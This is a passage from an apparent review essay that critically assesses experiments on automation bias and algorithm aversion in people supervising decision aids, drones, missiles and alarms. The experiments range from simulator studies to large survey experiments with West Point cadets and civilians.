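The experiment is weak evidence about real controllers. The students made two decisions each, on paper, while classmates timed them with stopwatches. They had no moving display to watch and no other missiles to supervise. Only about 32 of them saw a wrong recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain analysed accuracy with McNemar's test, which compares two answers from the same person, but different people received the right and wrong recommendations.

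Cummings and Guerlain also do not report how students performed with the conflicting intelligence and no ranking, so the harder briefing may have caused some of the extra mistakes. They acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect, and planned to reconsider recommendations once controllers had practised on a better simulator. The result justified caution about a new weapon, but it does not show that ranked advice is generally bad.

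### Looking without seeing

The Tomahawk test could not show why students followed wrong advice. They might have ignored the intelligence, heard it without taking it in, or understood it and trusted the computer more. Manzey and colleagues designed two experiments that help separate these explanations, which Parasuraman and Manzey's attention theory had left open.

Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on and an aid gave a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks and valves to see their readings, and the software recorded every click. The training had included an explicit warning to check the aid's diagnoses.

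In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid and 14 did not. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. They had spent no more time on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the mistake had slowed down.

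In the second experiment, with 88 new participants, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked people what they had seen. Eleven had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

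Three of the four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much too low. They may never have taken in the reading, or they may have seen it and then misread or misremembered it to match the diagnosis, which would be closer to confirmation bias. After the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues thought confirmation bias unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous, but four people are too few to settle the matter.

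A record of clicks does not prove that an operator considered the evidence. An investigator who relied on that record might wrongly conclude that the operator had knowingly overruled the evidence.

The second experiment also tested the effect of experience with the aid. Some participants saw the aid fail at the start of the session and others did not. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The table shows how many participants accepted the wrong diagnosis.

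| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One early failure of the aid reduced the share of people who made the error from 20 to 5 per cent. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct advice, but people who had seen it fail kept checking more thoroughly. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among those who had not.

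A longer run of correct advice did not make people more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. This counts against the idea that operators become more careless with every uneventful hour. However, the longest run lasted only about two hours, whereas operators work with the same system for months or years.

The first experiment also seems to conflict with the icing study. One version of the aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary repairs, and a third carried them out once the student approved. The share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions. But all three versions displayed the same wrong diagnosis, whereas the command display in the icing study added a wrong instruction to a wrong description. Manzey and colleagues could also have missed a moderate difference, because only 14 students used each version.

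### Planning a strike against the clock

A deadline leaves less time to check automation, so people might rely on it more. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this with a simulated missile strike in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plans obeyed the fixed rules but were usually not the best possible. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to replan.

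Among the 16 people whose data the researchers could use, time pressure doubled the odds of calling on the automation. A rise from one person in three to one in two, for example, would double the odds. Time pressure did not significantly change how often people used three common sequences of actions, such as browsing, evaluating and selecting, or how well they performed overall.

The new orders shortened the time and also gave people a second plan to make, so some of the extra calls on the computer may be due to the extra work. Calling on the computer more often is automation bias only if people ignore contrary evidence when they do it. One participant, who trusted the automation and considered its plan good enough, asked for a new plan after the orders changed, adjusted it slightly and got the best score in the high-pressure version.

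Other participants made the opposite mistake. Some refused to use an algorithm they did not know, and several said afterwards that they should have used it but were under too much pressure to think of it. The study had too few participants and too little training to show whether time pressure changes how people solve the problem. It suggests that a tool can help in an emergency only if people have learned to use it beforehand.

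### Checking suggestions from AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. One example it cites is an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

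Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the second group rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong figures through. They also rejected fewer correct figures. The extra effort made them more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but a more detailed analysis found no difference.

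Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. However, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptical workers. With an AI that is usually right, sceptics' unnecessary corrections could outweigh the errors they catch.

The kind of error also mattered. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelled or invented figures but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Since nobody did the task without suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many of the missed errors were due to automation bias and how many to a poor grasp of the rules.

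Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not change how the annotators treated later ones, whereas the early failure in Manzey's simulator did affect the students. The simulator's warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so the students knew something had gone wrong. The annotators seem to have had to spot the early errors themselves, and anyone who missed them had no reason to become more careful.

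### Whether the findings hold for experts

Most of these participants were students or online workers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue that this may explain much of the automation bias found in research on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their recommendations). They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on their own kind of work. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or experts doing tasks outside their normal job. Where experts did show the bias in their own kind of work, the evidence for it was much weaker.

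This pattern is useful, but counting studies is a rough measure. A small study of experts can easily miss a moderate effect, and the studies differed in more than their participants. Many that found the bias asked people to predict uncertain future events, which may encourage reliance on a computer. The review's breakdown of the nine studies also adds up to ten.

Low motivation is not the whole explanation either. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus for accuracy. It made no difference, but the bonus was small and only the top tenth could win it. The students in Manzey's experiments passed a test before taking part and checked nearly all the necessary readings, yet some still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

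The strongest evidence that experts are vulnerable too comes from pilots, whose job includes planning routes around storms and dealing with ice. The pilots in Layton's experiment averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and their performance had no apparent relationship to their flying experience. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits also sometimes remembered expected cues that had not been there. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

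The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because people who know a job well may still not judge independently when the computer gives its advice. Ziadeh and Knoche note that experts can often decide by looking directly at the data, which gives them something to compare with the recommendation. Layton's pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong, but the finished route gave them little reason to zoom in on the part of the map where this mattered. In the icing study, the contrary evidence was a physical sensation during an emergency.

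A drone operator's expertise might therefore protect them better in some tasks than in others. An experienced operator can probably recognise a drilling rig in a clear picture before reading the computer's label. If the picture is blurred and the label appears with it, the same operator may have no independent opinion to compare with the computer's. Experience also teaches people about an aid's mistakes only if they find out about them, as Manzey's students did from the red light. An operator who sends Drone 3 to the farm will usually learn whether the launcher was real, but one who accepts the label "harmless" and leaves the drone at the bridge may never find out.

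## Simulator studies of one operator supervising several vehicles

Most of the experiments on decision aids gave people one vehicle or process to think about. An operator with several vehicles has to divide attention among them, and checking a recommendation for one may keep another waiting. This makes bias harder to identify, because an operator who skips a check may be trusting the computer too much or may be dealing with something more urgent.

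### Why vehicles wait

Robotics researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can control with a measure called fan-out. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give the basic formula:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the operator has time for three other drones in between, so the fan-out is 4.

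The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time and that the operator notices at once. Mitchell and colleagues therefore add two delays to the interaction time. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator helps another, or wait because the operator has not realised that it needs help. They attribute the second delay to a loss of situation awareness (noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next). If each drone in the example waits one minute in the queue and five minutes unnoticed, the fan-out falls from 4 to 2.

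*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of problems that operators had not noticed. Even under management by exception, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. Displays may contribute to the problem. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, notes that many interfaces scatter information among camera feeds, data panels and flat maps.

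Checking recommendations can also lengthen the queue by more than the time the checks take. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time:

average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

Suppose a large fleet sends its operator one request a minute on average, and each takes 42 seconds to handle. The operator is busy 70 per cent of the time, and a request waits about a minute and a half on average. If the operator adds a 12-second check to every request, they are busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to about eight minutes. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the practical limit on the time an operator is busy at about 70 per cent.

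An operator who checks less as the fleet grows may be making a sensible trade-off. Few multi-vehicle studies have tested for automation bias by planting wrong recommendations and comparing people with and without the aid. Most measure scores, delays or workload, and bias is only one possible explanation for their results.

### Acting before the computer does

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones, with decision aids of differing accuracy. They compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Mitchell and colleagues report that management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, although people did not always find it less work. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones increased.

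The result supports requiring a person's approval, but it is indirect evidence about bias. People may have performed better under consent because they caught more of the aid's mistakes, or because approving each action helped them keep track of the mission, including when the aid was right.

Ruff and colleagues later compared management by consent with management by exception again, using two or four drones, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. Under management by exception, when the computer announced an action, participants usually carried it out themselves before the time limit expired, which the designers had not intended. This effectively turned management by exception into management by consent, so the experiment may have compared much the same behaviour in both conditions.

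A follow-up with four drones varied the time people had to veto an action. Performance was still similar under consent and exception, but shorter time limits raised workload and worsened performance. A designer who shortens the veto period to speed up a system could therefore lose some of the benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who acted early may not have been evaluating the computer's recommendations properly, or may not have trusted them. Failing to evaluate them properly would be a sign of automation bias. Distrust is harder to reconcile with what people did, since someone who distrusted a recommendation would have more reason to veto it than to carry it out. People may also have acted early just to clear a pending item from the screen. Adding some wrong recommendations would help separate these explanations. Someone who carries out wrong actions as quickly as right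 ones is probably not evaluating them, while someone who distrusts the recommendations should check them first and reject the wrong ones.

### Four drones and a crowded schedule

Mitchell and colleagues ran a simulator experiment in which one person supervised four drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, but the participant had to get them to 19 targets on time, keep them away from enemy defences, and respond to changes in orders. Each target had a short period for arming and firing. The researchers compared four kinds of scheduling support.

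| Support | Level of automation | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed deadlines and expected arrival times in a table |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the same information as coloured timelines |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended which targets to delay |
| Super active | 6 | Showed the timelines, and armed and fired unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

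The 12 participants were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel, and nine had some experience as pilots. Three people used each kind of support. After at least 90 minutes of training, each participant completed two half-hour missions, one with 7 changes to the plan and one with 13.

Mitchell and colleagues expected the active version to help because earlier studies had favoured intermediate levels of automation. In the busier mission, however, operators performed worst with the active version, and significantly worse than with the super active version (p = 0.032). In the quieter mission, performance did not differ significantly among the four versions.

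The researchers trace the problem to a button for requesting a later deadline. People using the active version made the most requests, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). They often kept asking for a delay until the last moment, when approval had become unlikely, while other drones waited. They also tended to overlook how a delay would affect a drone's later targets.

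According to Mitchell and colleagues, the highlighted warnings encouraged this by drawing attention to several future bottlenecks at once, so people tried to perfect the whole schedule when they needed to deal with the next few minutes. The computer's recommendations always removed the conflict they addressed but sometimes created another, which could prompt a further adjustment. People with the plain table requested delays only for deadlines they were about to miss, and did better than the researchers had expected.

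This over-adjustment of the schedule does not fit neatly under either automation bias or algorithm aversion. The participants took the computer's warnings seriously, perhaps too seriously, but they also kept changing the plan themselves. The count of requests does not separate those that followed the computer's recommendations from those that were the participants' own ideas. With only three people per version, one or two who kept rescheduling could also have produced much of the difference.

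Mitchell and colleagues describe an evaluation by Roth and colleagues of a prototype for supervising several vehicles. Operators understood what the computer's plans told the vehicles to do but not why it had chosen them, so they could neither judge how good a plan was nor predict the effect of changing it. Later trials have tested displays that address this difficulty by giving reasons.

### Problems that nobody noticed

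Problems that participants had not noticed accounted for 63 per cent of the drones' waiting time in the quieter mission and 72 per cent in the busier one. Queues accounted for only 5 and 11 per cent respectively. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous the vehicles are, because the person still has to keep up with events.

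Longer unnoticed waits were strongly correlated with lower scores (r = −0.89), partly because of how the researchers defined the two measures. A missed target lowered a person's score and also added 30 seconds to the waiting time, so the two would have been correlated even if waiting did no further harm.

People using the passive and active versions often watched the timelines and neglected the map. Some let their drones fly straight through enemy defences, and others tried to fire at one target while their drone was circling another. These lapses resemble omission errors, because the map plainly showed the problem and the timeline did not. The software sounded an alarm only when a drone was already under fire. But the researchers did not set out to test omission errors, and people can also neglect a map because they are overloaded.

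Automation bias could be seen most clearly when headquarters cancelled a target. A red message and a sound announced the change, but in the super active version the computer would still fire once the drone was in position unless the participant updated the plan or vetoed the shot. Across all versions, participants wrongly destroyed one target in the quieter mission and seven in the busier one.

The report's summary links these errors to the super active version. The detailed results show a similar tendency under manual control, where a person had to give every order to fire, and no significant difference between the four versions. Forgetting a cancelled order can therefore explain the mistakes, even if operators placed no special trust in the computer. Under the super active version, though, forgetting was enough to destroy the target, because the computer fired unless the operator stopped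 it.

Evidence that people became complacent under the super active version is also weak. They answered questions from headquarters about as slowly as people under manual control, which suggests that keeping track of the computer took effort, though bored people might also answer slowly. Their ratings for understanding the current situation were the highest of the four groups, but those ratings depended partly on avoiding unnoticed delays at targets, and the computer prevented many of these by firing on time.

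### Eight, twelve and sixteen missiles

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) ran a larger study with Navy personnel, who were closer to the real job than the students in their earlier paper test of missile recommendations. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles and redirected them in flight. They performed worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Mitchell and colleagues therefore describe operators as able to manage up to 12, while Chen and colleagues give 16 as the limit. Both numbers are well above the four drones in the scheduling experiment, probably because a missile flies itself, never has to land and needs a decision only when someone wants to redirect it.

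Chen and colleagues also report that participants often chose a missile that could do the job but was not the best available. Psychologists call this heuristic satisficing, or settling for a good enough option. It can be the right approach under time pressure. If finding the best missile would take another minute and the target may move in that time, it is better to use a good one immediately. The choice would be an error only if the participant had time to compare the missiles, or if using that missile left a later target uncovered.

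Operators supervising more missiles also had more tasks competing for their attention. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes experiments with 42 Navy participants in the same simulator. Participants received questions through a chat window, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. They had heard repeatedly in training that redirecting missiles was their highest priority and answering questions their lowest, yet many answered every question before turning to an urgent redirection.

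Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after learning that they had to redirect a missile. Chatty participants performed somewhat worse overall, with a correlation of −0.29 (p = 0.008). A correlation of that size would need about 80 independent observations to reach that p-value, so the analysis seems to have counted most people more than once, which would make the evidence weaker than it appears. Cummings describes the analysis as exploratory.

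The behaviour looks like a recency effect because people turned their attention to the newest message, but the message affected what they worked on rather than what they believed. They could have judged every target correctly and still redirected the missiles too late.

### Ignoring alarms and watching the gauges

Operators also depend on automation too little. The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is responding promptly when it sounds, and reliance is assuming all is well while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed problems should reduce reliance.

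Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, studied how 39 student pilots depended on an automated alarm. Each flew a single simulated drone to a series of targets, inspected them by camera, looked for smaller hidden targets on the way, and watched gauges for ten equipment failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth had one that gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew whether their alarm was imperfect and which kind of mistake it tended to make. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

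| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time on gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
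| Hidden targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

While inspecting a target, pilots who had frequent false alarms detected fewer than half of the failures. Pilots with no alarm detected 92 per cent in the same circumstances, so an unreliable alarm was worse than none. Most of the alarms were still genuine, and a pilot who checked the gauges at every alarm would have caught nearly every failure.

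The eye-tracking data help explain this. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone system took about 12 seconds longer to look at the gauges than those with the perfect one. Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then spent more than seven extra seconds making sure the failure was real. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so these delays could use up most of the available time.

Pilots whose alarm missed some failures looked at the gauges as soon as it sounded, but while it was silent they watched the gauges more than even pilots with no alarm did. The extra watching did not improve their detection of failures. They also found fewer hidden targets, although the differences in that task were only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

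This study measured dependence more directly than studies that recorded only scores, because it tracked where and when the pilots looked. It gives good evidence of under-reliance on the alarm that gave false warnings. But the pilots' performance on their most important task, inspecting the main targets, hardly varied between the groups. Some may have reasonably decided to finish an inspection before checking another doubtful alarm.

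*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two further experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. When the aids were unreliable, false alarms were again associated with poorer handling of equipment failures, and misses with poorer performance on other tasks. Dixon and Wickens conclude that compliance and reliance are relatively independent. The earlier eye-tracking results suggest that they are not fully independent, since pilots with frequent false alarms watched the gauges about twice as much as those with a perfect alarm. People who find an alarm unreliable in one way may also distrust it in others.

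Both studies varied the workload of controlling a single drone. When one operator supervises several drones, even a low rate of false alarms per drone could cause frequent interruptions. If each of four drones gives one false alarm every 40 minutes, the operator hears one about every ten minutes. An operator interrupted this often might begin to ignore alarms from the whole fleet, including those from a drone whose alarms have always been right.

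Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested 131 people in a two-hour simulation with multiple drones and found that reliance on the automation declined over time. The attention theory of complacency predicts that reliance grows when a system works without trouble, so this result is evidence against it, at least over two hours. The decline would be an improvement only if people had been relying on the aid too much. People could have relied on it less because they had seen it make mistakes, which would be reasonable, or because they were tired, which might lead them to stop using good advice.

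### A drone's picture that no longer matches the road

Recent studies examine teams of different types of vehicles, whose sensors may disagree. For their master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos of an unmanned ground vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. The participants' average age was 28, and only six had military experience.

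In the main part of the experiment, the ground vehicle stopped at a possible obstacle, such as a parked truck or a pile of logs, and the participant had to decide whether it should continue or hand over control. The screen showed the vehicle's live view and a picture the drone had taken earlier. In the analysed trials, the live view always showed a clear road, while the drone's picture showed either the same clear road or an obstacle blocking it.

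Participants took control in 31.8 per cent of cases when the drone's picture showed an obstacle and in 7.6 per cent when it did not. Each person made four decisions in each condition, so these rates correspond to about 42 and 10 of 132 decisions. Conflicting pictures did not significantly lengthen decisions, which averaged 3.6 seconds overall.

This design comes closer to a direct test of how people weigh machine-supplied evidence, because only the drone's picture changed. When the views conflicted, people chose the live one about two-thirds of the time. This is the opposite of automation bias towards the drone, and it is a sensible use of newer information, since a truck can move in ten seconds. People also rated the ground vehicle's information much more reliable than the drone's (5.7 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale).

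The cases where people took control are harder to interpret. Some participants may have given an outdated picture too much weight. Others may have understood that it was outdated and still taken over as a precaution, because doing so required almost no effort. The video ended as soon as they decided, and nobody had to drive the vehicle. Fewer people might have taken over if it had meant ten minutes of difficult driving while another vehicle waited.

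Several participants were unsure when the drone had taken its picture, and two thought the drone was following the ground vehicle. They would have been mistaken about how old the picture was, which a time label could correct. Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time difference between the two views.

A production error could also have hidden a real effect of conflict on decision time. In three of the four kinds of video, the drone's picture reappeared several seconds before the request for a decision, giving people extra time to think. Because every conflict involved an obstacle that was not there, the experiment could not show whether people would dismiss a drone's correct warning of a danger that the ground vehicle had missed.

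Despite the misleading pictures, only three participants said they would have preferred a system without the drone's view. Many valued the view for planning ahead, and it may have helped them decide where to look even when they did not believe what it showed.

### From small teams to swarms

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, studied people watching for hazards while supervising autonomous ground and aerial vehicles. Participants rated their own situation awareness higher with touch-based signals, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual signals alone, and did not report a higher workload. Touch-based signals could therefore reduce the number of unnoticed problems, which accounted for most of the waiting time in the four-drone experiment. But people who feel well informed may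 still follow a wrong recommendation, and questionnaires about awareness and workload cannot detect this.

One person can supervise far more than 16 vehicles if the vehicles coordinate among themselves. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023) in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. At that scale an operator can't check each robot's decisions, and mostly sets goals and limits and handles exceptions.

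In a swarm, bias could enter at a different point, because the computer decides which of a hundred situations to bring to the operator's attention. If it wrongly treats a farm as unimportant, the operator may never see a picture of the vehicle there or receive a recommendation that they could reject. To measure automation bias in swarms, researchers would have to establish both what the operator missed and what an attentive operator could have found in the time available.

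## Survey experiments with soldiers and civilians

Most of the simulator studies tested a few dozen people and included few wrong recommendations. Survey experiments are less realistic but larger. Participants judge a handful of pictures or scenarios on a screen, often within 15 minutes, so researchers can insert wrong advice at random and reach thousands of people, including soldiers.

### The aircraft-identification task

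In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked people to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The task runs as follows:

1. Participants learn to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They practise on five aircraft with no time limit, and find out after each one whether they were right.
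3. They then judge ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Something partly hides the features in the first five pictures, and completely hides one feature in the harder last five.
4. After each first answer, they receive a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey describes this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training.
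5. They keep their first answer or switch.

Both advisers were fictitious. The researchers randomized the source, description and correctness of the advice, and in one of the nine conditions they gave no advice and no chance to switch.

Participants show automation bias, specifically a commission error, when they abandon a correct answer to follow wrong advice from the AI. They show algorithm aversion when they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. The task cannot measure omission errors, because the survey asks for an answer every time.

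It is harder to say whether switching was a mistake, because participants could not know that the advice was right only half the time and therefore worthless on average. They had only the description of the adviser and their own practice score. The researchers measured participants' accuracy, but not how accurate participants believed the adviser to be.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. On average, respondents identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Most therefore had little reason to stick to a first answer when a supposedly trained adviser disagreed.

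Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time contradicts a person's first answer in about half of all rounds, however skilled the person is. If nobody changed an answer that the advice agreed with, participants changed their answers in a little under half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

Horowitz and Kahn's main claim concerns background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about the right amount. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent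 at the top.

The curve has the predicted shape, but it shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong to switch. It is odd to read a 20 per cent switching rate as aversion in novices but a 16 per cent rate as good judgement in experts. The appendix has better evidence, from participants who did badly in practice. Of the switches that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, about half were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

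However, only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1. Switching peaked near the average score, so the people with "a little knowledge" were ordinary members of the public.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

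| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Switched after advice, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues do not explain why they give two sets of switching rates, but in both, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians. Cadets also followed wrong advice less than half as often. The last two rows are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate that civilians followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

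Both rates are far below the 65 per cent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed in the flight simulator. Those students had a reason to trust their aid because it was usually right, whereas the survey's participants had only a one-sentence description.

Cadets also responded more than civilians to the description of the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while civilians switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Both kinds of adviser were equally inaccurate, so the cadets were responding to what they had been told about the system. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more than an untested one, but a false assurance of testing would have misled the cadets more than the civilians.

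### Are the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in algorithms is better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matches how reliable the algorithms are. The difference in practice scores may be a simpler explanation. People should follow an adviser only if it is right more often than they are, a threshold of 52 per cent for a civilian who is right that often and 77 per cent for a cadet who is right that often. The two could therefore apply the same rule and have the same opinion of the AI, yet switch at very different rates.

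The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap in following wrong advice remained. But practice scores based on five aircraft measure skill only roughly. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time in the long run will get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. Adjusting for these scores therefore removes only part of the difference in ability.

The figures for rejecting right advice are misleading evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the algorithm. The number of rounds in the analysis matches the number of easier rounds in which people should have received AI advice, which suggests that the analysis included rounds where the advice agreed with their first answer. If so, participants who were right, received matching advice and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice. The next table gives estimates of how many did this, using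 practice scores as a guide to how often first answers were right.

| Of every 100 easier rounds with right AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as rejecting the advice | 90 | 89 |
| First answer already right | 52 | 77 |
| First answer wrong, participant kept it | 38 | 12 |
| First answer wrong, participant corrected it | 10 | 11 |

On these estimates, civilians accepted the correction in about a fifth of the cases where they needed it, and cadets in about half. The cadets' first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice, so the gap may be smaller. But if those answers were still more accurate than the civilians' first answers, the cadets were less averse to good advice. The published comparison does not show this difference.

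Cadets therefore seem to have changed their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right, as well-calibrated people should. This may have little to do with AI, because a person who has learned the three features well knows which answers are guesses and can change those while keeping the others. Two further results also suggest this. Cadets switched about as often for the human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for the AI (6.5 per cent), and once the researchers controlled for group, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

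The two groups also differed in other ways. Many people gained experience with AI tools between 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft takes no technical knowledge. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously true of the decision to trust an algorithm. The cadets all came from one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit whether or not their answers were right.

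The study compared two existing groups without training either, although Defense One (2026) reported the result as evidence that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove West Point's teaching made the difference. The cadets were also not serving operators, who might have used the same aid for months and would have to live with the consequences of a mistake.

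### Soldiers who distrust or ignore the machine

Two other military experiments found little sign of automation bias. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets on a task closer to a drone operator's work. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a simulated remote weapon and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. Some clips had labels imitating the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

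The labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, and note that the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. But the cadets' unaided judgement was unreliable in one series of clips, in which the person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the statistical model is an ordinary logistic one, its estimates imply that cadets made the correct decision about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle but only 29 per cent for the camera, even in the clearer footage, which means they usually shot the person with the camera.

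Correct labels could therefore have helped the cadets a great deal, but they seem to have helped little or not at all. This result is closer to algorithm aversion than to good calibration, although with 81 participants the study could have missed an effect of several percentage points. The labels also appeared in the same clips as the objects they described, while the cadets were already watching the person's hands. An operator looking at a blurred shape on a farm has less visual information and may rely more on a label.

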